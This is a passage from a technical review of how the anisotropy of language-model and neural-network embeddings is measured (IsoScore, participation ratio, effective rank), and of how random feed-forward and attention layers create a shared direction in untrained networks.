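The published results agree with this formula. Rudman and colleagues prove that a cloud spread evenly over k of its d dimensions scores $(k-1)/(d-1)$, which is what the formula gives for PR = k. For samples from two-dimensional distributions, they estimate the number of dimensions in use as 1.6105 when the variances are 3 and 1, where PR is 1.6, and as 1.0281 when the variances are 75 and 1, where PR is 1.0267. For two coordinates with variance 1 and covariance 0.8, the formula gives a score of 0.220, and their sample scored 0.216.

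Rudman and colleagues compared IsoScore with four other measures and found that only IsoScore met all six of their requirements, such as being unaffected by the mean and by rotation. They did not test PR. Since IsoScore is a linear function of PR for any fixed d, PR divided by d would have performed almost as well.

The formula also makes small scores easier to interpret, because $PR = 1 + (d-1)\cdot\text{IsoScore}$. Rudman and colleagues found scores below 0.18 for the hidden states of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT. In 768 dimensions, a score of 0.18 corresponds to a PR of 139, and a score of 0.01 to a PR of almost 9. PR cannot be lower than 1, so a score of 0 means one dimension, which contradicts their statement that the hidden states of GPT and GPT-2 do not evenly use even a single dimension.

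Small differences in IsoScore matter in spaces with thousands of dimensions. When d is 4,096, a difference of 0.001 is about four directions. Meyer and Buys found that the score of Qwen3-8B stayed the same to three decimal places, but its PR could still have changed by up to about four. That would be a large change if the cloud was as flat as the one Holmström and colleagues measured in the same model.

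Rudman and colleagues also found no significant drop in IsoScore from earlier to later layers, while Ethayarajh found that mean cosine rises. Together, these results suggest that the common shift grows through the layers, but the spread, already uneven in the early layers, does not become much more uneven.

### Top-eigenvalue share and effective rank

In *The Shape of Learning*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) measure anisotropy as the share of variance along the first principal component, $p_1 = \lambda_1/\sum_i\lambda_i$. This score ranges from $1/d$ for an isotropic cloud to 1 for a line. They centre the vectors first, calculate the share in batches of at least 4,096 vectors and average over the batches. The score is easy to interpret, but it does not depend on how the remaining variance is distributed: a score of 0.5 is possible whether the other half of the variance lies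 along one direction or is spread over a thousand.

Effective rank comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, define it for any matrix through its singular values $\sigma_i$, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares $q_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

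$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big)$$

Entropy is highest when all shares are equal and zero when one share is 1. Like PR, the effective rank equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. It can take any value between 1 and the ordinary rank.

Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, shows that these measures belong to one family if all of them start from the eigenvalue shares:

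$$N_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Setting q to 2 gives PR. The result approaches the exponential of the entropy as q approaches 1, and $1/p_1$, the inverse of the top-eigenvalue share, as q goes to infinity. Raising q gives the largest eigenvalues more influence and never increases the count. For 30 personality traits measured in 617,180 Americans, Del Giudice obtained 17.5 dimensions with q near 1, 10.8 with q = 2 and 4.4 with $1/p_1$. He recommends the entropy version for general use and PR as a more conservative estimate, and considers $1/p_1$ too insensitive for most purposes.

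Effective rank is computed under two conventions, using the singular values of either the covariance matrix or the centred data matrix, which has one row per vector. The singular values of the covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, and those of the data matrix are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the values more equal and so raises the effective rank. Roy and Vetterli's definition allows either matrix, and their worked example uses a covariance-type matrix.

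The table shows how much this matters for two clouds. The first has eigenvalues 4, 1, 1 and 1. The second is the earlier example, with 767 coordinates of variance 1 and an outlier dimension at ±50, so its largest eigenvalue is 2,500.

| Measure | Eigenvalues (4, 1, 1, 1) | 768 coordinates, one at ±50 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-eigenvalue share | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Participation ratio | 2.58 | 1.71 |
| IsoScore | 0.53 | 0.0009 |
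| Exponential of entropy, eigenvalues | 3.17 | 8.2 |
| Exponential of entropy, their square roots | 3.79 | 643 |

In the larger cloud, PR suggests an almost complete collapse, while the effective rank of the data matrix suggests that the vectors use most of the space. Both calculations are correct. The outlier direction holds 77% of the variance, and the other 767 directions share the rest equally. A reported effective rank can't be interpreted unless the paper states which convention it uses.

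Centring matters just as much. Suppose the large coordinate is 50 in every vector. Its variance is 0, so PR is 767 after centring. Without centring, its squared values average 2,500, which gives the same figures as in the right-hand column, including a PR of 1.71. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reports the same effect in its own data. Without centring, the mean direction dominated and the absolute values were smaller.

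This is also relevant to the unembedding matrices in which Kulkarni and colleagues found both a high effective rank and a high mean cosine. Their score is the effective rank divided by its largest possible value, computed without subtracting the mean. The score is still 0.84 even when a strong common shift gives every vector a coordinate of 50, because the square roots in the formula reduce the influence of the one large direction.

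### Cumulative residual variance

In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced cumulative residual variance, a measure that compares two sets of vectors in the same space. In their study, one set contained the average vector for each speaker and the other the average vector for each speech sound. To calculate the measure for a set Y with respect to a set X, they remove the principal directions of X from Y one at a time, starting with the strongest, and record the share of Y's variance that remains after each removal. They plot this against the cumulative share of X's variance removed, and the score is the area under the resulting step curve. The score is 1 if the two sets vary in perpendicular directions, because removing X's directions then leaves Y's variance unchanged.

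Comparing a set with itself gives a measure of isotropy, which they call self-CRV. Removing direction k takes away a share $p_k$ of the variance and leaves $\sum_{j>k}p_j$, so that step of the staircase has width $p_k$ and height $\sum_{j>k} p_j$. Adding up the areas gives

$$\text{self-CRV} = \sum_{k<j} p_k\, p_j = \frac{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{PR}\right)$$

For the eigenvalues 4, 1, 1 and 1, the value is 0.31. The curve must be a staircase, because straight lines between the recorded points would enclose an area of one half for any set of eigenvalues.

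Mohamed and colleagues found that self-CRV ranked their sets of averages in the same order as IsoScore multiplied by the number of dimensions. This is because self-CRV depends only on PR, and IsoScore times d is $(PR-1)\cdot d/(d-1)$, which is practically PR − 1 in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Agreement between the two measures is therefore not independent evidence. Self-CRV also levels off quickly as PR increases. It is 0.45 at a PR of 10 and 0.495 at 100, and it never reaches 0.5. It therefore suits small sets, such as averages for 39 speech sounds, better than thousands of hidden states.

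### Why small samples look anisotropic

All these measures are unreliable when there are few vectors. The formula that links PR to squared cosines shows the reason. With n vectors of equal length, n of the n² pairs consist of a vector and itself, and each of these has a squared cosine of 1. They add about $1/n$ to the average. For two different vectors drawn independently, the expected squared cosine is $1/PR$, where PR is the value for the whole distribution. The sample value is therefore approximately given by

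$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{PR} + \frac{1}{n}$$

Chun and colleagues derive a more general version with an extra term for experiments that record only some of the coordinates, such as recordings of a few hundred neurons out of millions. That term drops out for a network whose coordinates are all available. An isotropic Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) has a true PR of d, so the PR of a sample of n vectors is about $d/(1+d/n)$. With 768 vectors in 768 dimensions, the sample PR is about 384 and the IsoScore is about 0.5, although the true score is 1. With ten times as many vectors, the score is still only about 0.91.

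The error is largest for clouds that use many directions. A cloud with a true PR of 10 would have a sample value of 9.9 if it were also estimated from 768 vectors. Keeping the error in PR below 10% takes roughly nine times as many vectors as the true PR, or more. Small samples distort the top-eigenvalue share less in absolute terms. With as many vectors as dimensions, random variation makes the largest eigenvalue of an isotropic cloud about four times too large, but in 4,096 dimensions that only raises the share from 0.02% to 0.1%.

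In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) measured the isotropy of embeddings of 10,000 Wikipedia texts in up to 4,096 dimensions. They argue that IsoScore is stable once there are more vectors than dimensions. This is too optimistic in general, because 10,000 vectors sampled from a perfectly isotropic distribution in 4,096 dimensions would score only 0.71 instead of 1. Their conclusions still hold, because correcting for sample size raises their highest score in a 4,096-dimensional space only from 0.112 to 0.117.

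Two features of hidden states make the problem worse than the formula suggests. Hidden states from the same text are not independent, so 10,000 tokens from 20 documents contain less information than 10,000 tokens from separate ones. Hidden states also differ in length, and a few very long ones can make PR very low. Suppose 999 vectors come from an isotropic distribution in 768 dimensions with variance 1 in each, so that they are about 28 units long. Adding one vector of length 1,000 lowers the sample PR from more than 400 to about 3. Recalculating PR without the longest vectors is a simple check for this effect.

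Noise can have the opposite effect and raise PR. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) averages the hidden states of each token over many contexts and then measures PR across these averages. Each average contains some random error, which is spread roughly evenly over all directions and makes the cloud look rounder. Suppose the true variance is 100 in each of 10 directions and zero in the other 758. An error with a variance of only 1 in every direction would raise PR from 10 to about 30. The variance behind this error differed by a factor of 700 between the random seeds in that study, which could easily make the measured PR differ between models whose true PR is the same.

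Chun and colleagues correct for sample size by leaving out the terms in which the same vector or coordinate occurs twice. To remove noise, they use two measurements of the same inputs. *Through the Looking Glass* similarly splits the contexts into two halves. The errors in the two halves are independent, so products between the halves keep the shared structure while the errors cancel on average.

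### Shrinkage and IsoScore*

An isotropy score optimised during training has to be computed from small batches, which may contain fewer vectors than the space has dimensions. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) developed IsoScore* for this situation in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* and used it as a penalty that can raise or lower isotropy during fine-tuning.

They stabilise the covariance matrix with a technique called shrinkage, which mixes the matrix of the batch, $\Sigma_X$, with that of a much larger sample, $\Sigma_S$:

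$$\Sigma_\zeta = (1-\zeta)\,\Sigma_X + \zeta\,\Sigma_S$$

The remaining steps are the same as in IsoScore, but use the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_\zeta$. With ζ = 0, the result is the ordinary IsoScore of the batch. One passage of the paper swaps the two weights, but only the version above matches the paper's algorithm.

Rudman and Eickhoff tested the method on a 768-dimensional Gaussian distribution with variances of 10, 6, 4 and 4 in four directions and 1 in the others. They give its true score as 0.86, and the PR formula gives 0.867. Plain IsoScore was far too low in batches with too few vectors, while shrinkage made the estimate much more stable even with 700 vectors. The size of the improvement follows from the sampling formula, where shrinkage changes the error term from $1/n$ to $(1-\zeta)^2/n + \zeta^2/m$ for a batch of $n$ vectors and a larger sample of $m$. With their values of $n =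 700$ and $m = 75{,}000$, the expected score is 0.44 without shrinkage, 0.70 with $\zeta = 0.5$ and 0.83 with $\zeta = 0.8$.

A larger ζ is not always better, because training needs the score's gradient, which measures how the score responds to small changes in the network's weights. Only the batch matrix contributes to this gradient, since $\Sigma_S$ stays fixed between recalculations. With ζ = 1, the score would be accurate but have no gradient. $\Sigma_S$ also becomes outdated as the network changes, so Rudman and Eickhoff recalculate it after each epoch (a full pass through the training data).

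The original IsoScore is differentiable, although "Stable Anisotropic Regularization" says it is not, because it picks out the diagonal of a matrix, and gives this as a second reason for the new version. IsoScore depends only on the number of dimensions and the participation ratio (PR), which can be written as $(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2/\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The numerator and denominator are smooth functions of the covariances, so IsoScore has a gradient whenever the vectors vary, and it can be calculated without the eigenvalues. The main advance of IsoScore* is its shrinkage of the covariance estimate.

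If no larger sample is available, researchers often add a multiple of the identity matrix to $\Sigma_X$. This makes the calculation more stable, but like the evenly spread noise described above, it makes the vectors appear more isotropic than they are.

### What the eigenvalues leave out

Centring the vectors removes any shift common to all of them, so none of these measures can detect it. Rudman and colleagues found that the coordinates of GPT-2's mean vector range from −32 to 198, but this vector has no effect on IsoScore. A full description needs at least one measure of shift and one of spread.

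The eigenvalues also don't show which directions have the most variance, because rotating a cloud changes its directions but not its eigenvalues. A PR of 1.7 could come from a single outlier dimension or from a direction that involves all coordinates equally, and in either case the direction could reflect word frequency, position or meaning. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the principal components, as Mu and Viswanath did when they compared the leading ones with word frequency.

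Equal eigenvalues also do not imply a round cloud. Points evenly spaced around a circle have an IsoScore of 1 in the plane, even though a circle is a one-dimensional curve. Four tight clusters at the corners of a square have the same score. Curvature is a practical concern for token embeddings. Bernas and colleagues cite evidence that token spaces are curved and do not form a single smooth surface.

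Mixtures cause a related difficulty. Rudman and colleagues describe a "skewered meatball", which combines points from a three-dimensional ball with points from a line through its centre. They require a good measure to give 0.5 when half of the points come from each. By the PR formula, IsoScore does so only if the variance along the line is three times the ball's variance in each direction. If the two variances are equal, the score is 0.83. The score therefore depends on the length of the line as well as on how many of the points lie on it.

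Measures of intrinsic dimension are more suitable for curved shapes. They estimate how many coordinates are needed to describe the points locally. One such measure, TwoNN, compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The more dimensions the points fill, the more similar these two distances tend to be. Tsukagoshi and Sasano applied TwoNN and IsoScore to gte-Qwen2, a model whose 3,584-dimensional text embeddings depend on an instruction describing the task. The third column converts their IsoScores into PR.

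| Instruction for | Intrinsic dimension | PR from IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 10.8 | 22 |
| Classification | 22.0 | 20 |
| Search queries | 31.9 | 280 |

The intrinsic dimension doubles from clustering to classification, while PR falls slightly. From classification to search queries, the intrinsic dimension rises by less than half, but PR becomes 14 times as large, so neither measure can substitute for the other. Intrinsic dimension does not reflect how evenly the variance is spread. In tests by Rudman and colleagues, another estimator of it gave 2.0 for two-dimensional clouds whether the variance ratio was 1, 3 or 75.

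Finally, the results depend on the scale of each coordinate. Standardising the coordinates in the example with one at ±50 raises PR from 1.7 to 768. Del Giudice describes whether to standardise as a choice between the covariance and correlation matrices, and advises researchers to state which they used. In transformers, the learned scale in layer normalisation also rescales each coordinate, so hidden states can have quite different scores before and after that step.

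### The measures compared

The table assumes large samples and, except for the first two rows, centred vectors.

| Measure | From least to most isotropic | Affected by common shift | Affected by uneven spread | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 1 to 0 | Yes | Hardly | One large coordinate can determine it |
| Partition-function score | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | Depends on vector length |
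| Participation ratio | 1 to d | No | Yes | Too low in small samples, too high with noise |
| IsoScore | 0 to 1 | No | Yes | Same as PR; small differences can mean several directions |
| IsoScore* | 0 to 1 | No | Yes | Depends on ζ and on the larger sample |
| Top-eigenvalue share | 1 to 1/d | No | Largest direction only | Same value for very different remainders |
| Effective rank | 1 to d | No | Yes | Depends on whether it uses eigenvalues or their square roots |
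| Self-CRV | 0 to (1 − 1/d)/2 | No | Yes | Barely changes once PR is above about 100 |

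## How random feed-forward layers push vectors toward one direction

Before any training, a feed-forward layer with random weights can give unrelated inputs similar output vectors because of its activation function. ReLU never returns a negative number, so each coordinate it produces has a positive average, and all the vectors lean toward the direction in which every coordinate is equal.

Its size follows from two averages. Suppose the values entering an activation function φ follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For two unrelated inputs these values are independent, so the average product of the two outputs is the square of the average output. In a layer with many coordinates, dividing by the average squared output gives the cosine:

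$$\cos = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}[\phi]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}[\phi^2]}$$

For standard normal inputs, ReLU's average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.40, and its average squared output is 1/2. In a wide random layer, the cosine between the output vectors for two orthogonal input vectors is about the square of the first number divided by the second, which is $1/\pi$, or 0.318. The cosine is about 0 for any activation function whose outputs average zero.

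The layer's second matrix doesn't remove the shift, even though its weights are drawn around zero. *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets* (Brock, De and Smith, 2021) explains why. The weights in any particular row almost never sum to exactly zero, so each output coordinate is shifted by a constant, equal to 0.40 times its row's sum. Together these constants form a vector whose direction is random but the same for every input. Widening the layer doesn't shrink these constants, because under the usual scaling of the weights, the typical size of a row's sum stays the same.

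Brock and colleagues fed random noise to an untrained image network with 600 layers and no normalisation. The squared mean of its channels (the coordinates of an image network) grew with depth until it exceeded their variance. The squared mean stayed near zero when they removed the ReLUs or subtracted each row's mean from its weights. In a version with batch normalisation, the output of each residual branch had a variance of about 0.68 instead of the expected 1. This matches the theory, in which 1/π goes into the mean and leaves a variance of 1 − 1/π, or about 0.68.

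The same shift can decide how an untrained classifier sorts its inputs. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) gave pictures of cats and dogs to untrained convolutional networks. Networks with tanh and average pooling most often split the pictures about evenly, while those with ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each group, most often put them all in one class. For a single wide hidden layer, they prove that the inputs split evenly if and only if every hidden unit averages zero over the data. They measure the bias by dividing the variance of the output means by the variance across inputs. For vectors of equal length, this is the ratio $\bar c/(1-\bar c)$ of shift to variance, which is 0.47 after one ReLU layer.

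### The cosine map of a ReLU layer

To follow the shift through several layers, we need the output cosine for inputs at any angle θ. Let x and y be inputs of length 1, and let w hold the random weights of one unit, which then receives w·x and w·y. Only the part of w in the plane of x and y matters. If this part has length r and lies at an angle α from x, the unit receives r cos α and r cos(α − θ). ReLU lets both through only when both are positive, which happens on an arc of width π − θ. All angles α are equally likely and r² averages 2, so the average product is

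$$\frac{2}{2\pi}\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\alpha\,\cos(\alpha-\theta)\,d\alpha=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi}$$

For identical inputs (θ = 0) this is 1/2. Dividing by that value gives the cosine map:

$$\cos\theta_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

A second random matrix leaves angles almost unchanged if it is wide, so the formula also holds for a complete feed-forward layer without normalisation or a residual connection. Starting from perpendicular inputs and applying it repeatedly gives these values:

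| Random ReLU layers | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.318 |
| 2 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.605 |
| 4 | 0.681 |
| 5 | 0.736 |
| 10 | 0.872 |

Each layer increases the cosine between two vectors whenever it is below 1, so the cosine keeps rising toward 1 with depth. Two exactly opposite inputs become perpendicular after one layer. However, the cosine approaches 1 slowly. When the angle θ is small, each layer reduces it by about $\theta^2/(3\pi)$, so after L layers the angle is roughly 3π/L and the cosine is roughly 44/L² below 1. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) reports a consistent result, with 100 ReLU layers bringing every starting cosine, from −1 to 1, into the range from 0.996 to 1.

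These formulas assume infinitely wide layers. In *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Jakub and Nica (2023) show that in a network of finite width n, random fluctuations shrink the angle by a further factor of about $e^{-1/n}$ per layer, so over many layers the angle decays exponentially. This correction fits their simulations of networks 256 units wide much better than the infinite-width formula does. The fluctuations shrink the angle as much as the infinite-width effect does when θ is about 3π/n, which happens when the network is about as deep as it is wide. Language models have thousands of units per layer and rarely more than a hundred or so layers, so the infinite-width formula is accurate enough for them.

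### Symmetric activations and the earlier theory

Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the positive and negative outputs of a tanh layer cancel to an average of zero, and the outputs for two unrelated inputs have an expected cosine of 0. The same cancellation happens in each later layer, so the average stays at zero at any depth.

Symmetry prevents a layer from creating a shift, but it does not remove one already present in the inputs. Francazi and colleagues find an initial bias when the inputs lie between 0 and 1 instead of being centred on zero. In their theory, extra layers amplify an existing bias but cannot create one.

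Activation functions between the two extremes produce intermediate shifts. *MLPs at the EOC* (2025) gives the cosine map for functions made of two straight lines, φ(x) = ax + b|x|, where the first term is symmetric in the same sense as tanh and the second is never negative for positive b. With c for the old cosine, the new one is

$$c+\Delta\,\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-c^2}-c\arccos c\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

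ReLU has a = b = 1/2, so Δ is 1/2 and the formula reduces to the map above. A leaky ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by 0.1 has a Δ of 0.40 and maps perpendicular inputs to outputs with a cosine similarity of 0.26. For the absolute value, Δ is 1 and the cosine similarity is 0.64.

Researchers knew most of this before anyone applied it to transformers. In *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009), Cho and Saul derived the angular formula for ReLU and its layer-by-layer recursion. They wanted similarity functions that would let support vector machines, an older type of classifier, imitate large neural networks.

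*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) analyzed how the correlation between two inputs changes with depth. Nearby inputs either converge or move apart, depending on the variances of the weights and biases. With strong random biases, any two inputs converge. Biases are a second source of common shift because every input receives the same bias vector, but they have no such effect if they start at zero, as they commonly do. *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* (2018) described the rise of the average cosine toward 1 as an unavoidable problem for deep ReLU networks.

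### Token preferences in untrained language models

Unlike these simple stacks, transformers have attention, normalisation and residual connections, and usually a smoother activation function than ReLU. Li and colleagues tested whether the shift still appears in transformers. They fed sequences of random tokens to untrained models and recorded the highest-scoring token at the last position. The models were a small GPT-2-style network with 12 layers and 768 coordinates, a larger one with 1.2 billion parameters, and a small LLaMA-2-style network. The table gives the share of sequences for which each model predicted its most frequent token, for two random seeds.

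| Untrained model | Sequences of 64 tokens | Sequences of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 style | 2.60%, 3.00% | 5.20%, 6.75% |
| 1.2B GPT-2 style | 3.95%, 5.20% | 6.35%, 10.20% |
| Small LLaMA-2 style | 0.06%, 0.09% | 0.07%, 0.07% |

An even split among 50,000 tokens would give each token 0.002%. In the GPT-2-style models, the top token's share is far higher, and it grows with model size and sequence length. The top token changed with the seed even though Li and colleagues kept the token embeddings and the unembedding matrix fixed, so the layers in between must determine which token it is.

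The mean hidden state links anisotropy to the tokens that untrained models predict most often. Li and colleagues averaged the normalised final hidden states over 2,000 sequences and multiplied the result by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each token. In 76 of 100 untrained models, the highest-scoring token was also the one the model had predicted most often. A shift shared by all hidden states adds the same set of scores to every prediction, and the token that gains most from it is predicted unusually often.

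The preference is tiny in the LLaMA-style model, although Li and colleagues count that model as further evidence that the preference is robust. Its most frequent token came up 6 to 9 times in 10,000 sequences, where chance alone would typically produce a maximum of 4 or 5. A likely reason is its activation, SwiGLU. A SwiGLU layer computes two projections of the hidden state, passes one through a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. The second projection is negative as often as positive, so in a wide random layer the product averages about zero and unrelated inputs stay nearly perpendicular. The two designs also differ in normalisation and weight tying, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SwiGLU. If this explanation is right, SwiGLU layers start with almost no common shift, and the large shifts in trained models that use them must come mostly from training.

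### Which parts of the network produce the shift

To separate the contributions of attention and feed-forward sublayers, Li and colleagues built 12-layer GPT-2-style networks and removed one type or the other from each. They replaced the token embeddings with random Gaussian vectors of the same scale, so that no two sequences could share a token. Then they measured the mean cosine similarity between the last-position hidden states of different sequences.

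| Network | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Attention and feed-forward layers | 0.46 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 0.25 |
| Attention only | 0.0001 |

The value for attention alone is indistinguishable from zero. Feed-forward layers therefore start the shift, and attention nearly doubles it. In a simplified network without normalisation or residual connections, the cosine rose quickly with ReLU and stayed near zero with tanh, as the theory predicts.

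Layer normalisation allows GELU to create a shift in these models by keeping its inputs large enough. Near zero, GELU is almost the straight line x/2, which is symmetric, and its asymmetry shows only over a wider range of inputs. Li and colleagues report that the values entering GELU have a standard deviation of about 0.55 with layer normalisation and 0.011 without it. For perpendicular inputs to one random GELU layer, a formula in *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* by Tsuchida, Pearce and colleagues (2020) gives a cosine between the outputs of 0.107 at the larger scale and 0.00008 at the smaller one.

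The same calculation helps explain why the larger model had stronger preferences. Li and colleagues draw the first matrix's weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 whatever the model's width. After layer normalisation, the values entering GELU have a standard deviation of $0.02\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.55 for 768 coordinates and 0.91 for 2,048. This raises the cosine produced by a single layer from 0.107 in the smaller model to 0.17 in the larger one. Width is only part of the explanation, because the larger model also has twice as many layers.

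Tsuchida and colleagues show that repeated GELU layers, unlike ReLU layers, need not drive the cosine all the way to 1. If normalisation resets the inputs to a standard deviation of 0.55 before every layer, and there are no residual connections, the cosine levels off at 0.62 according to their formula.

Residual connections slow the rise further, probably because the hidden state after many layers is a sum of many outputs of similar size, so each new output can change the total only a little. Adding up the outputs in this way, with the GELU formula for each layer, gives a cosine of 0.24 after 12 layers, close to the 0.25 that Li and colleagues measured. They attribute the slower rise to the connections preserving the diversity of the original inputs. That explanation is weaker because, with their initial weights, little of the input is left to preserve. If the inner vector has the usual 3,072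 coordinates, the first feed-forward layer adds an output with about 13 times the variance of the input.

### How attention amplifies an existing shift

At random initialisation, attention scores are small, so softmax gives nearly equal weights to all available tokens. Li and colleagues therefore model attention as a plain average over T tokens. Averaging unrelated vectors with mean zero only makes them shorter, and averages from different sequences remain perpendicular. But if the vectors have a common shift, averaging raises their mean cosine, as it does when researchers average token vectors to represent sentences.

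Suppose that every token has passed through one random ReLU layer, and scale the resulting vectors to length 1. Any two of them now have an expected dot product of 1/π, whether or not they come from the same sequence. Let $y$ and $y'$ be the averages of two different sequences. Every pair that contributes to their dot product consists of two different tokens, so the expected value is still

$$\mathbb{E}[y\cdot y']=\frac{1}{\pi}$$

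The squared length of one average involves T² pairs. In T of them a vector meets itself, with a dot product of 1, and in the other T(T − 1) the expected dot product is 1/π. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y\|^2=\frac{1}{T^2}\left(T+\frac{T(T-1)}{\pi}\right)=\frac{T+\pi-1}{\pi T}$$

Dividing the first result by the second gives the cosine between the two sequences:

$$\bar c=\frac{T}{T+\pi-1}$$

In their simulation, Li and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.31 after one ReLU layer. Adding a second ReLU layer raised it to 0.49. Averaging T = 128 vectors instead raised it to 0.98, matching the calculated value, because averaging divided the variance around the mean by 128 and left the mean unchanged.

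A complete model contains the same operation but reaches only 0.46, because the residual connection adds each average to a hidden state that still differs from token to token. Including uniform attention in the layer-by-layer sum described above gives 0.49, close to the measured value. Some gap is expected because the calculation ignores that tokens early in a sequence have few others to average over.

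Attention does make the tokens within one sequence alike without any help from the feed-forward layers, an effect related to rank collapse. For L layers of plain averaging over all tokens so far, Li and colleagues approximate the mean cosine within a sequence as

$$1-\frac{1}{L^2}\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)$$

The approximation works well for three to five layers but is too high for deeper networks. For long sequences and L = 12, it gives 0.993, while the exact expression in the proof gives 0.987. The paper also concludes that short sequences contract more. In the formula, this dependence on sequence length T comes entirely from including each token's cosine with itself, which is always 1. These self-pairs make up a larger share of all pairs in a short sequence.

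### A shift without uneven spread

All these measurements are cosines, so they show that the vectors share a common shift, but not that they are spread unevenly around it. The spread could be as even as the number of vectors allows. For example, if n vectors of equal length all have the same cosine c < 1 with one another, they are equally far apart, so after centring their variance is the same in each of the n − 1 directions they span.

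*Sparsity-depth Tradeoff in Infinitely Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes how the cosine between inputs changes with depth. With ordinary ReLU layers, in which about half the units are active, it approaches 1. With sparser layers, in which only 30% are active, it levels off below 1, and the table of similarities between inputs has one value on the diagonal and a single smaller value everywhere else.

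The ReLU cosine map leads to the same pattern if the inputs are perpendicular and the layers very wide, because every pair starts with the same cosine and passes through the same formula. So the theory predicts something like cloud A, at least for random inputs. In real text, some pairs start much closer together than others because sentences share words. Li and colleagues don't report eigenvalues or a participation ratio for their untrained models, so we can't tell from their experiments whether uneven spread is also present before training.

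### How much of the initial direction survives training

Training can remove at least some effects of the initial shift. In a classification task with equally common classes, a network cannot become accurate while it assigns most inputs to one class. Francazi and colleagues found that this bias toward one class disappeared as accuracy improved, and that stronger initial biases took longer to disappear.

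Li and colleagues argue that a trace still survives in language models. They trained a model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and compared its checkpoints with its own untrained version. For each comparison, they fed both versions the same 10,000 random sequences and chose the 50 coordinates of the final hidden state with the largest averages in the untrained model. They then checked whether the inputs that gave a coordinate a high value before training still did afterwards. The correlations were small but consistently higher than those with a model trained from another seed, although the two distributions overlapped.

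They turned this into an ancestry test called SeedPrint. It compares coordinates with large averages in both models and checks whether the correlations are higher than expected by chance. For four LLaMA-style models trained on about 10 billion tokens, the test matched each to its own initial state, with p-values between 0.0006 and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. It found no match between models with different seeds, even though all four were trained on the same data in the same order. Qwen-style models gave similar results.

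The test also identified models derived from the trained LLaMA-2-7B, including one trained on a further 500 billion tokens. This is weaker evidence about initialisation, because those models started with what LLaMA-2-7B had learned as well as any trace of its random weights.

Even the comparisons with the untrained models don't show that the common shift survives training. SeedPrint uses a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of a coordinate's values across inputs. A common shift adds the same constant to a coordinate's value for every input, so it leaves that order unchanged. The correlations therefore show that a trained network retains a little of its initial response to inputs. Testing whether the shift survives would require comparing the direction and relative length of the mean vector before and after training. The LLaMA-style design also had hardly any token preference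 before training, which adds to the doubt.

Li and colleagues also studied the effect of token position. If the attention output at position i is the average of i unrelated vectors, its variance is proportional to 1/i, so the first token's output varies far more than later ones. They suspected that this imbalance leads to attention sinks, where heads in trained models direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. To test this, they trained small LLaMA-style models with the attention output at position i multiplied by either $\sqrt{i}$ or $\sqrt{i/T}$, where T is the maximum length. Both factors equalise the variances across positions at the start of training.

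The first factor made attention sinks less common, and the second almost eliminated them. With the second factor, perplexity (lower is better) changed little, going from 21.33 to 21.02 on one test set and from 30.36 to 30.48 on another. With the first factor, it rose to 21.95 on the former test set and fell to 28.70 on the latter. Li and colleagues conclude that the initial imbalance causes the sinks. But the factors stayed in place for all 200,000 training steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the starting state from the effect of permanently changing the architecture. Applying the correction only at the start, or only later in training, would distinguish the two.

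## How random self-attention makes token vectors alike

Random self-attention makes token vectors alike by giving every token in a sequence nearly the same average, whereas random feed-forward layers do it by pushing vectors toward a shared direction.

The averages are so similar because the initial attention scores are small. BERT's initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. For normalised hidden states with 768 coordinates and heads of 64 coordinates, the scores therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.31. In a sequence of 512 tokens, the largest attention weight is typically only 2.4 times the average weight.

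### A sequence of three tokens

Take a sequence with the vectors (5,0), (0,5) and (1,1), whose mean is (2,2). Suppose each token has a score of 0.29 with itself and 0 with the other two. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Leaving out the value matrix, the first token's output is

$$0.4\,(5,0)+0.3\,(0,5)+0.3\,(1,1)=(2.3,\,1.8)$$

| Input | Output | Input minus mean | Output minus mean |
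|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (2.3, 1.8) | (3, −2) | (0.3, −0.2) |
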